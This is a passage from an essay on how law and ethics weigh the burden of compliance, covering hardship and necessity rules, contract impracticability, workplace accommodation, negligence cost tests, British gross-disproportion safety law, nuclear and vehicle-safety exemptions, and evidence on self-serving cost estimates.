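The Majalla was a civil code that Ottoman jurists compiled in the 1870s from one of the main schools of Islamic law. It opens with a list of maxims, several of them about hardship. One is that hardship brings relief. Jurists used it to explain entire institutions, such as loans, as well as exceptions for individuals. The idea is much older than the code. The Qur'an lets people who are ill or travelling postpone the Ramadan fast, and lets a starving person eat otherwise forbidden meat.

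Under another maxim, necessity makes forbidden things permissible. This would justify far too much on its own, and related maxims limit it. Necessity permits only what the need requires, and only while the need lasts, so a starving traveller may eat just enough forbidden meat to survive. A person also may not remove one injury by inflicting a similar one. For example, a man may not save his field from a flood by turning the water onto his neighbour's.

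The maxims also provide that necessity does not cancel another person's right. The code's example is a hungry man who eats someone else's bread and must later pay for it. The Minnesota judges reached the same conclusion about the steamship at the dock, and Feinberg reached it about the backpacker in the cabin. Suárez's account differs, because on it the starving man takes nothing that the owner could reasonably withhold. If the bread had become common property, it would be hard to see why he should owe anything for it. The Majalla's rule seems better because it lets the hungry man eat at once without making the owner bear the loss just for being nearby.

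### Contracts that become too expensive

In contract law, a person who complains of a burden has usually agreed to it, often for payment. Courts are therefore less willing to excuse her than canon lawyers are to excuse someone who never chose the rule.

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that supplies most of the American law on sales of goods. Section 2-615 releases a seller when performance becomes impracticable because of an event that both parties had assumed would not happen when they made the contract. Under the official comment, increased cost alone is not enough, since fixed-price contracts are meant to guard against changes in price, but a severe shortage caused by a war, an embargo or the unexpected closure of a major source of supply may be. So a timber merchant who promised planks at last year's price must deliver them after an ordinary rise in the market, but perhaps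 not after a war has closed the only port. If he can still fill some orders, he must tell his customers promptly and divide what he has fairly among them.

The UNIDROIT Principles, model rules for international contracts published by an intergovernmental institute in Rome, include a set of articles on hardship. A party must perform even if doing so has become more onerous. Hardship exists only if events fundamentally alter the balance of the contract, because one side's costs have risen or the value of what it receives has fallen. The events must also have come to light after the parties made the contract, and the disadvantaged party must have been unable to foresee or control them and must not have accepted the risk. That party may then ask the other to renegotiate, but must normally keep performing in the meantime. If the talks fail, a court may end the contract or adapt it to restore the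 balance.

Under section 275(2) of the German Civil Code, a debtor (anyone who owes a performance) may refuse to perform if the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the creditor's interest in the performance. The standard illustration is a ring that falls into a lake after the owner has sold it but before she has handed it over. She could recover it by draining the lake, but the buyer's interest in an ordinary ring would not justify the effort. The court must also consider whether the debtor is responsible for the obstacle. If the seller threw the ring into the lake because another buyer had offered more, she has to make a greater effort to recover it than if she had dropped it by accident.

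This test almost reverses Scheffler's. Suppose the buyer would lose 100 units of welfare by not getting the ring. With an M of 10, Scheffler's prerogative would let the seller stay out of the water if recovering the ring would reduce her own welfare by more than 10 units. The German test would not excuse her even if she stood to lose somewhat more than 100, because the disproportion must be gross. Courts do not measure welfare, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that a promise strengthens the duty as well as cancelling the prerogative.

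A general rise in prices seldom helps the debtor, because the test compares the debtor's effort with the creditor's interest. If timber becomes three times as expensive, the planks are worth three times as much to the buyer too. German lawyers deal with such cases under section 313, which applies when the circumstances on which the parties based their contract have changed seriously. As under the UNIDROIT Principles, the first remedy is to adapt the contract, and a party may withdraw only if adaptation is impossible or unreasonable.

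A debtor who may refuse to perform may still have to pay. A seller who is excused from draining a lake to recover the ring she sold loses her claim to the price, and she may owe the buyer damages if the ring was lost through her fault.

### Undue hardship at work

In American employment law, a worker may ask for an exception to a workplace rule because the rule is especially burdensome for her, and the employer may object that granting the exception would burden the business too much. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for qualified workers with disabilities unless this would cause undue hardship, which it defines as significant difficulty or expense. The Act directs courts to consider the cost of the accommodation, the employer's resources and the nature of its operations, so a lift that would be an undue hardship for a small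 bookshop may not be one for a national chain.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964, like the later Americans with Disabilities Act, excuses employers from accommodations that would cause "undue hardship," but courts long read the phrase much less generously to workers in religious cases. In 1977 the Supreme Court remarked in *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* that an employer need not bear more than a trivial cost, and many lower courts treated this remark as the test. A worker who kept the Sabbath could therefore lose her case over a few hours of overtime pay, even though a worker in a wheelchair could require her employer to spend a good deal.

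The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Gerald Groff, a Christian postal worker, would not work on Sundays, and the Postal Service had begun delivering Amazon parcels that day. Colleagues had to cover for him, the Service disciplined him, and he eventually resigned. The justices held unanimously that to refuse a religious accommodation, an employer must show a burden that is substantial in the overall context of its business. They sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether Groff's absence had imposed such a burden. They also declined to adopt all the disability case law, so the standards for religion and disability are now closer but not identical.

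The decision restricts which kinds of burden count, as well as how large they must be. Effects on other workers matter only if they affect the conduct of the business. Colleagues' dislike of a religion, or of accommodating it, does not count, because otherwise the employer could rely on the prejudice that the statute forbids. As in Sobel's example of the complaint about property rights, the size of the loss is irrelevant.

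### What the burden is compared with

These rules all require the burden to be proportionate to something else, but they differ on what. They also differ on what duties a person has once she is excused.

| Rule | What the burden is compared with | What the person may still owe |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic grave difficulty | The importance of the law in that case | The parts that she can still perform |
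| Jewish positive commandments | Her wealth | Spending up to a fifth of it |
| Necessity in the Majalla | The need that she is meeting | Payment for what she took |
| UNIDROIT hardship | The original balance of the contract | Renegotiation, and performance in the meantime |
| German Civil Code, section 275(2) | The creditor's interest | Damages, if the obstacle is her fault |
| Undue hardship at work | The employer's business and resources | Any other accommodation that it can afford |

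Comparing the burden with a person's own means protects her from ruin, but it may excuse her from something that others badly need. Comparing it with the other side's interest prevents this, but it can leave a poor debtor with a crushing obligation because the creditor wants the performance so much. German courts can soften this result by appealing to good faith, and the American disability statute lets courts consider both the cost of an accommodation and the employer's ability to pay.

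Canonists and contract lawyers both care whether a burden could have been foreseen, but for different reasons. Under Suárez's third ground, the legislator's failure to foresee a difficulty suggests that he did not mean the law to cover it. The person bound by the law could not have negotiated over it, so her own foresight is irrelevant. The timber merchant, by contrast, could have charged more, bought his stock early or written a clause about wars into the contract. If he foresaw the danger and did none of these things, he presumably accepted the risk. A foreseeable burden therefore counts against someone who had a chance to plan for it or be paid for it, but it would make little sense to tell a worker with a hereditary illness that she should have foreseen her disability.

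Several of the rules also require people to ask before they depart from a requirement. Aquinas's citizens must ask their ruler, and UNIDROIT's disadvantaged party must ask the other party. After *Groff*, an employer who has found one accommodation too costly must still consider others, such as voluntary shift swaps. Asking first often leads to a less burdensome solution, and it keeps the person who would benefit from being the only judge of whether the burden is heavy enough. When there is no time or nobody to ask, a duty to report the departure afterwards can serve some of the same purposes, as it does for the couple who marry without a priest.

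## The cost of precautions in safety law

Safety law mostly considers cost when it decides what the duty is. An employer who leaves out a precaution because it would have cost far more than it was worth needs no exception, since the law never required the precaution. Someone who pleads hardship, by contrast, usually accepts that a rule binds her and asks to be released from it.

### Why people may impose some risks

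A duty not to harm others seems to imply a duty not to risk harming them. If a man may not shoot his neighbour, he presumably may not fire into the neighbour's hedge in the dark either. But nearly everything people do puts someone at risk. A woman driving to work could run over a child, and a landlord who installs a gas boiler could poison his tenants. A duty never to impose risk would forbid both activities. Robert Nozick, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, therefore asked how small a probability of harm can be and still violate the rights of the person exposed to it.

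Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two replies to that problem. One is that there is a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The other is that rights are not absolute, so imposing a risk may infringe a right and still be justified.

A threshold leaves out how many people are at risk. If the threshold were one in a million, a factory could expose each of 10 million people to slightly less than that, and about ten of them would die without the factory violating anyone's rights. A threshold also leaves out how easy the risk is to avoid. A driver ought to switch on her headlights if doing so would halve a tiny risk, even one already below the threshold.

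The second reply avoids both problems because it compares the risk with what people would have to give up to avoid it. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) develops a view of this kind, which considers the rights of both the people who impose risks and the people exposed to them. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018) explores a stricter limit, under which it is wrong to impose a risk of irreparable harm. This limit seems right for a badly built dam above a city, but it would also rule out driving, since every car journey carries some risk of death. To allow driving, the limit has to exempt small risks, and someone must again decide how small.

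The burden of avoiding risk therefore has to count somewhere, but it doesn't follow that each person may give extra weight to her own burden. A ban on driving would be absurd because everyone would lose by it, including pedestrians, who eat food delivered by lorry. Someone can accept that traffic rules should allow for this loss and still deny that a driver may put off repairing her brakes because money is tight. The argument for counting the burden is weaker when the people at risk get nothing in return, as when a smelter's fumes drift over a village across the border.

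### Whether an organisation can have a prerogative

Safety duties fall mostly on organisations, and Scheffler's prerogative was not designed for them. It rests on the fact that each person has a point of view from which his own projects matter more than their impartial value warrants. A company can own property, sign contracts and follow a plan, but it has no life that could go well or badly. The other grounds for such a permission fit companies no better, since White's division of responsibility makes each person responsible for her own life and Lazar appeals to the moral status of persons.

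Any claim on a company's behalf must therefore be based on losses to people. If a precaution costs $1 million, shareholders may receive less, customers may pay more, or workers may lose their jobs. These losses are real, and they have to be counted in a fair decision. But under Scheffler's rule, a manager may multiply only her own loss, such as a smaller bonus. The shareholders' losses fall on other people, so she may not multiply them, just as she may not multiply the injuries that the precaution would prevent.

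Even if a manager may use the owners' prerogatives on their behalf, as a solicitor may sign for a client, the owners can give her only permissions they have. On the no-harm version of Scheffler's rule, a shareholder may not protect his dividend by putting someone else's hand in danger, so he cannot authorise a manager to do it for him. If larger losses get more weight per unit, the claim is weaker still when the cost is spread, since $1 million divided among 50,000 shareholders is $20 each.

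Some small organisations have a better claim. A baker who has mortgaged her house to open a shop may lose her home and her life's work if she has to install a new ventilation system. The burden is hers, even if a company owns the oven. An amateur orchestra is an intermediate case, since its members may have built their lives around it but none would be ruined if it closed. The baker and the orchestra both have the kind of burden that a prerogative is meant to protect people from, though this doesn't permit them to endanger others. For a large company, whether it makes cars, chemicals or AI systems, the cost of a precaution is better treated as an ordinary loss to various people, with no multiplier.

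### The Hand formula and Lord Reid's objection

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the American judge Learned Hand (1947) stated a rule that treats cost in this way. In January 1944 the barge Anna C was moored in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour. After a tug's crew handled her lines, she broke loose, struck a tanker and sank. Her bargee, the man in charge of her, had gone ashore the previous evening. If he had been aboard, he could have raised the alarm in time to save her. The court had to decide whether her owner was partly at fault for leaving her unattended.

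Hand identified three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose an unattended barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing a loss of $50,000. The expected loss is $50 a day, so under Hand's formula the owner must hire an attendant for $20 a day but not for $80. Hand did not use figures himself. He held that, in a crowded wartime harbour, it was fair to require an attendant aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had a good reason to be away. He left open whether one had to be there at night, and remarked that a barge should not be a prison, so the burden included the attendant's loss of freedom as well as his wages.

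The usual defence of the formula is that people as a whole are richer without a precaution that costs more than the accidents it would prevent. This is convincing when the same person pays for the precaution and bears the risk, as a barge owner largely does when her own barge is in danger. It is less convincing when one party saves the money and another gets hurt. If B is greater than PL, the company that omits the precaution is not negligent, so under a negligence rule its victim gets nothing. The shipowner who kept the Reynolds tied to the dock in Duluth also acted reasonably, but he had to pay for the damage to the dock.

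In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords considered whether a cricket club was liable for an injury outside its ground. A ball hit out of the ground had struck Miss Stone as she stood in the road outside her house. Balls had reached the road only about six times in some thirty years. The Lords held that the club was not liable, because the risk was so small that a reasonable person would feel justified in disregarding it. Lord Oaksey made the legal version of the argument from paralysis when he said that people could guard against many foreseeable risks only by almost complete isolation.

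Lord Reid agreed with the result but, unlike Hand, thought a court should consider how likely and how serious an injury would be, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. In his view, if a club could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk to others, it should not play there at all.

The two judges disagree when a substantial risk is expensive to remove. Suppose that balls from another ground injure a passer-by every ten years, doing £20,000 of harm each time, and that a fence high enough to stop them would cost £5,000 a year. The expected harm is £2,000 a year, so under Hand's formula the club may play on without a fence. On Lord Reid's view, if the risk is substantial, the club must build the fence or find another ground. His view seems fairer to the passer-by, who gets nothing from the cricket, but it cannot be right for every risk. A fire engine on its way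 to a burning house may create a substantial risk to other drivers, and nobody thinks that it should stay in the station. Leaving it there would mainly harm the people in the house. The benefit to others justifies the risk in this case, and the club cannot claim such a benefit.

In Lord Reid's view, cost can help to excuse someone from removing a small risk but not a substantial one. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, a 1966 appeal, a ship had leaked oil into Sydney Harbour and the oil had caught fire. The chance of a fire had been slight, but stopping the leak would have been easy and would have saved the oil. Lord Reid held that a reasonable person neglects even a small risk only for some valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it.

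### Gross disproportion

Under British workplace law, cost counts for a wider range of risks but carries less weight than Hand gives it. The main case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner, and his widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road, and an owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". The Board argued that shoring up its roads would cost too much.

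Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner succeeds only if he shows a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. He loses if the two are about equal, or if he brings no evidence of what the work would cost.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces most workplace safety law in Britain, applies the same test to duties under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Specialists call this reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Employers may reject a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit of reducing the risk. HSE calls the highest acceptable ratio of cost to benefit a "proportion factor" and thinks it should rise with the risk, but has never set its value. As a rule of thumb, some HSE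 inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

The disproportion factor can decide whether an employer must install a machine guard. Suppose that 50 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every year from an unguarded machine, and that a guard would reduce this to 1 in 100,000 for 20 years. Each worker's yearly risk falls by 9 in 100,000, so over 50 workers and 20 years the guard prevents 0.09 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, an illustrative figure, the guard is worth £180,000. If it costs £400,000, Hand's formula does not require it, because the cost is more than twice the expected loss it prevents. With a disproportion factor of 3, the employer must spend up to £540,000 and so must install the guard. With a factor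 of 2, the limit is £360,000 and the employer may leave it out.

The answer also depends on how the employer values deaths prevented in later years. Economists usually discount future benefits, so that a benefit next year counts for slightly less than the same benefit today. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* allows this but limits the rate for health and safety benefits to 1.5% a year, a figure from 2003. At that rate, the guard's benefits are worth about £155,000 and it costs 2.6 times as much, so he must still buy it if the factor is 3. If he used 3.5%, the lowest rate HSE accepts for future costs, the benefits would be worth about £128,000. The ratio would then be 3.1, and he could refuse to buy the guard.

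The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will last for 25 years. At 2003 values, which were £1,336,800 for a death, removing the risk is worth £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The sum is small because the explosion is so improbable. If an explosion were ten times as likely as the analysts estimate, the limit would be ten times as high.

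HSE also restricts what counts as a cost. An employer may include installation, maintenance and lost production, but he must subtract any savings and can't count the extra cost of a deluxe version. If he could fit the guard during a planned shutdown, he can't count the cost of a special one. Neither HSE nor the nuclear regulator, ONR, considers whether a particular employer can afford the measure. This fits the view that a company has no prerogative, though HSE's own reason is that it must keep competition fair. The rule is hard on the baker, who must meet the same standard as a supermarket chain, but his dough mixer can cause the same injuries.

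The disproportion factor works like Scheffler's M in reverse, since it gives extra weight to the people at risk. HSE's reason is partly practical. Estimates of cost and benefit are imprecise, and mistakes do more damage when the risk is high, so it is better to err on the side of safety. If that were the only reason, the factor should fall towards 1 as the estimates improve. But a worker could still object to facing a risk of death so that other people can save slightly more than his safety is worth on average. The employer creates the danger and keeps the savings, however accurate the estimates are.

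HSE's guidance seems to go too far in comparing each option with the present situation and requiring the one that leaves the least risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose that a simpler guard costs £100,000 and prevents 0.08 deaths, while the £400,000 guard prevents 0.09. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the £400,000 guard costs 2.2 times its benefit compared with doing nothing, so it passes. But compared with the simpler guard, it costs £300,000 more for £20,000 of extra benefit, a ratio of 15. In Mulgan's charity example, comparing only the extremes had the opposite effect and let a donor give nothing. Comparing each option with the next less expensive one avoids both problems.

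In practice, inspectors compare what an employer does with recognised good practice and seldom calculate anything. An employer cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice unless his alternative is at least as effective. HSE adds that even a practice universal in an industry may not be good enough. Nor can an employer use an analysis to justify an intolerable risk. For workers, HSE has suggested setting that limit at a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000. Above some level of risk, then, British law is consistent with Lord Reid's conclusion. It differs in the rare cases where a business could not exist without a dangerous design. Under the guidance, inspectors should then reduce the risks of that design instead of preventing the business from going ahead.

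### Proposals to change the British test

Some lawyers think that HSE gives too much weight to one judgment, *Edwards*. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the case was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act, under which employers can be prosecuted. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, reports that in 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. A taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton took up this criticism in November 2025. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, blames regulation for much of the high cost of British nuclear projects. The taskforce proposed asking simply whether a measure is proportionate, considering several aspects of the risk. Nail's law firm had already suggested a nearly identical test.

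How much the law would change depends on what "proportionate" means. If it means that a measure is required only when it is worth at least what it costs, British law would adopt Hand's formula and the £400,000 guard would no longer be compulsory. If the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit may still rise with the risk, little would change except the name of the test.

In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026, while keeping the present level of protection. A definition would be useful, since the document itself states the test backwards, as whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost. Read literally, that would excuse employers from the precautions that offer the best value. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026)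 reports that by the end of September a think tank had found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, and that some clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late.

The government says the nuclear industry has become too cautious. It cites a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation that a member of the public may receive from a nuclear site, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 from all sources. The comparison shows that the dose is small, but whether it is wrong to reduce it depends on the cost. The government's more important claim is therefore that the industry spends a great deal for no health benefit.

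It also wants the nuclear regulator to consider national security, economic growth and the climate. Under the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), an operator's compliance with the ALARP duty depends only on the risks and sacrifices of its own business. If a precaution delays a reactor and a gas plant runs for another year, the additional pollution does not count. There is a good case for counting it, because the people who breathe the pollution have as much at stake as the reactor's neighbours. But that case rests on harm to third parties, so it does not support letting an operator omit a precaution to protect its profits. A regulator who considers both the harm to third parties and the operator's profits may find it hard to keep them separate.

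### Rules that limit or exclude cost

Some American safety statutes restrict how regulators weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the government to set standards for toxic substances that protect workers' health as far as is feasible. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), cotton mills challenged a limit on cotton dust, which causes brown lung, a disabling disease. They argued that the government had to show that the benefits of the limit justified its costs. The Supreme Court disagreed, reading "feasible" to mean capable of being done. It held that Congress had already weighed costs and benefits by putting workers' health first wherever protecting it was achievable. Justice Rehnquist dissented because he thought the feasibility wording hid that Congress had made no real choice.

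Under a feasibility test, cost matters only when an industry can no longer pay. The lower courts had held that a standard can be feasible even if it drives some firms out of business, as long as the industry as a whole survives. The test protects workers much better than Hand's formula when precautions are expensive and the industry is rich, but it can protect them less when the industry is struggling. If the guard cost only £50,000 but the industry could not raise the money, the test would let employers omit a precaution worth £180,000. The Jewish limit of a fifth of one's wealth has the same weakness.

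The feasibility test does not require an industry to spend all it can afford on trivial risks, because the Supreme Court had held in a 1980 case about benzene that the government must first find a significant risk. According to the leading opinion, a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death significant, but not a one in a billion chance. The risk to the workers at the unguarded machine would easily pass that threshold, since a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 4.5 in 1,000 over a working life of 45 years.

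Nuclear law goes further and excludes cost altogether up to a certain level of safety. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" to the public. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule that it would order changes to existing plants only if they brought a substantial increase in safety that justified their cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule in court. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the commission may not consider cost when it defines or enforces adequate protection, but may do so when it decides whether to require more. The court struck down the rule because it did not clearly separate these two kinds of decision, and upheld a revised version two years later.

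The same machine guard would fare differently under each of these tests:

| Test | Must the employer buy the £400,000 guard? |
|---|---|
| Hand formula | No, because it costs more than the £180,000 of harm it prevents |
| Lord Reid in *Bolton v Stone* | Yes, if the present risk is substantial |
| Gross disproportion with a factor of 3 | Yes, since the limit is £540,000 |
| Feasibility | Yes, if the industry can pay for such guards and survive |
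| Adequate protection | Yes, if protection is inadequate without it. Otherwise cost may count |

Excluding cost gives people near a reactor a firm assurance, but the value of that assurance depends on what level of protection the commission considers adequate. The court accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, and the commission has never defined it by a single number. Commissioners worried about expense could therefore call a cheaper level of safety adequate without mentioning cost. If the test openly counted cost, they would at least have to publish their reasons.

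American radiation rules have long required that doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to drop this phrase and require stronger measures only as a worker's dose approaches the limit. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) notes that the commission still accepts the linear model, under which every reduction in dose lowers the risk of cancer. That makes the proposal harder to defend, because if there is no safe dose, a plant that could halve its workers' exposure for $100 has a reason to do so even when their doses are already below the limit.

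Supporters answer that the duty has no clear end. In the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark* (2026), the consultant Justin Friedman calls it a "moving target". The NRC expects doses to stay low without the duty, because working in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that some permitted doses could rise while staying under the cap. The NRC's argument applies to precautions that save a plant money, but not to those that cost it a little and benefit only its workers. Defining "reasonably" more clearly would address the complaint about uncertainty and keep the duty to take cheap precautions.

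### Exemptions for hardship

Many safety rules require a specific thing, such as a pair of mirrors or an emergency plan, regardless of what it costs a particular company. Regulators can therefore grant exemptions, which work much like dispensations in church law.

Section 50.12 of the NRC's regulations lets the commission exempt American reactors from its requirements. An exemption must be lawful, be consistent with national security, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be justified by special circumstances. One such circumstance is that compliance would cause undue hardship or other costs well beyond those the commission contemplated when it adopted the rule, or those that similar owners bear. The ordinary cost of complying with a rule is therefore not a ground for exemption, just as intrinsic difficulty, in Werts's sense, cannot suspend a church law. Even if an owner will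 go bankrupt without an exemption, the NRC must refuse it if granting it would create an undue risk.

Another special circumstance is that applying the rule would not serve its purpose. The NRC has let owners of permanently closed reactors scale back their emergency planning on this ground, since most of the accidents the plans are for can no longer happen. Suárez denied that a law stops binding merely because it is useless in a particular case, because he feared that people would excuse themselves from obeying. There is less reason for that fear when the owner must first persuade a regulator.

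Car makers can apply for temporary exemptions from federal safety standards under section 30113 of title 49 of the United States Code. The government must find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the safety law. It must also accept one of four grounds, of which only the first concerns the manufacturer's burden:

1. Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
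2. The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
3. It would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety.
4. Compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as other vehicles.

A manufacturer can plead hardship only if it made no more than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year, however large its losses. Applicants must disclose their accounts and describe their efforts to comply. The exemption lasts for up to three years. Small makers of sports cars have used it to gain time to fit advanced air bags, which are expensive to develop for a few hundred cars. The limit on size keeps the number of less protected drivers small.

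Companies that build automated vehicles have mostly relied on other grounds for exemption. In 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exempted Nuro's R2, a small electric delivery robot, from the requirements for mirrors and a windscreen and from part of the standard for reversing cameras. NHTSA granted the exemption under the provision for low-emission vehicles, which then allowed up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The R2 carried no people, so a conventional windscreen would not have protected anyone, and leaving it out could make the front softer if the vehicle hit a pedestrian. NHTSA required Nuro to report on how the vehicles performed and to stay in contact with the communities where they operated.

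In August 2025 NHTSA also exempted Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. The exemption covered demonstrations and came under a different section of the same law, which allows special exemptions for research and similar purposes. Zoox had certified in 2022 that its robotaxi met the standards, and NHTSA closed its investigation of that claim when it granted the exemption. Nuro, by contrast, had designed a vehicle that it knew would not meet them, so critics could have objected to a plea of hardship on the grounds that Nuro had brought the burden on itself. A better argument for both companies is that the standards assume a human driver. Regardless of the price of a steering wheel, that argument's success depends on whether the vehicle protects passengers and other road users well enough without a driver.

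## How reliably burdens are judged

A person who asks for an exception usually supplies the evidence for it. An employer says what the machine guard would cost, and a carpenter says how much she would lose by finishing the kitchen. They know more about these costs than anyone else, but they also gain if others believe the costs are high.

### Self-serving judgement

Even people who are trying to be accurate tend to judge in their own favour. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of subjects read the same file about a real lawsuit between a motorcyclist and a car driver. One subject played the motorcyclist, who wanted $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess, and the two then bargained over a settlement for real money. When subjects learned their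 roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When subjects learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% of the pairs failed to settle.

Subjects guessed privately and were paid for accuracy, so the gap was not just bluffing. Those who knew which side they were on seem to have given more weight to the facts that helped them. In a later experiment, some subjects had to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining, and only 4% of their pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Telling subjects about the bias did not help, apparently because they expected their opponents to have it.

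Babcock and Loewenstein also report a field study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, in which teachers' unions and school boards named districts as comparable to their own. Average salaries were about $700 a year higher in the districts the unions named than in those the boards named. Some of these lists may have been tactical, so the laboratory results are better evidence of sincere bias.

None of these people was estimating a burden. Housework is a closer case. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites a finding that husbands and wives tend to overestimate their own share of it. They need not be selfish to do so, because a husband sees all of his own cooking but often misses his wife's. Similarly, a company's managers notice every hour that their engineers spend on a safety rule, but not the accidents that the rule prevents.

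A claim to an exception also depends on what other people would lose by it, and people sometimes prefer not to know. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let subjects choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, subjects saw only their own payoffs. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking $6 would give the stranger $5 and do no harm. Subjects could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half did not. When the payoffs were the original ones, fewer than two fifths of subjects chose the equal split.

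Each group in that comparison had fewer than 20 people, but Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, in which even the experimenters could not tell who had made which choice. Sharing responsibility had a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version in which two people decided together and the stranger lost out only if both were selfish. Each was then much more likely to choose the selfish option.

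Only a few dollars were at stake in these games, and regulators and lawsuits, as well as managers' consciences, may deter a firm from omitting a precaution. Still, the results suggest that checking a firm's cost figures is not enough, because the figures may be accurate even if its managers have never commissioned a study of the danger to the neighbours.

### Forecast and actual costs of regulation

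Few people check how heavy an individual's burden turned out to be. Regulation provides better evidence, because American agencies have to estimate the cost of a major rule before they adopt it, and researchers can sometimes find out afterwards what companies spent. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares the two figures for 28 rules, mostly about pollution and safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

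The Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of the US Congress, examined several rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in more detail in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995).

| Rule | Forecast | Actual spending | What the forecast missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride in plastics plants, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | A better way of making the plastic that also reduced exposure |
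| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Modernisation of the mills to meet foreign competition |
| Lead in smelters that recycle scrap, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million | Smelters' reliance on respirators and hygiene instead of new equipment |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more | Hospitals' decisions to go further than the rule required |
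| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year | A switch to resins containing less formaldehyde |

OSHA reduced the permitted exposure to vinyl chloride from 500 parts per million to 1. The industry and OSHA's own consultant both said this was infeasible, but producers achieved it within 18 months. When cotton mills challenged OSHA's cotton dust rule in the Supreme Court, the estimated cost was more than three times what they eventually paid. But part of the saving was luck, because the mills bought cleaner machines mainly to compete with foreign firms.

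The lead figures need more caution because smelters spent little by not doing most of what the rule required. In 1994 the air in most plants still contained more lead than even the previous limit allowed. OSHA's consultant also expected three steel firms to spend $91 million on a rule about coke ovens, and they spent $5–7 million, largely because they had not fully complied. Such low spending does not show that full compliance would have been cheap. Harrington and colleagues therefore also compared forecast and actual unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. For rules from OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the unit cost forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high.

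Later reviews give a more mixed picture. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) summarises a 2005 White House review that found 16 cost forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. In a British study, five of eight were too high and two too low. Forecasts for eight Dutch rules were, taken together, only 13% too high. Benefits are hard to predict too. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* reports that a newer set of reviews found benefits overestimated for 10 of 22 rules and underestimated for six.

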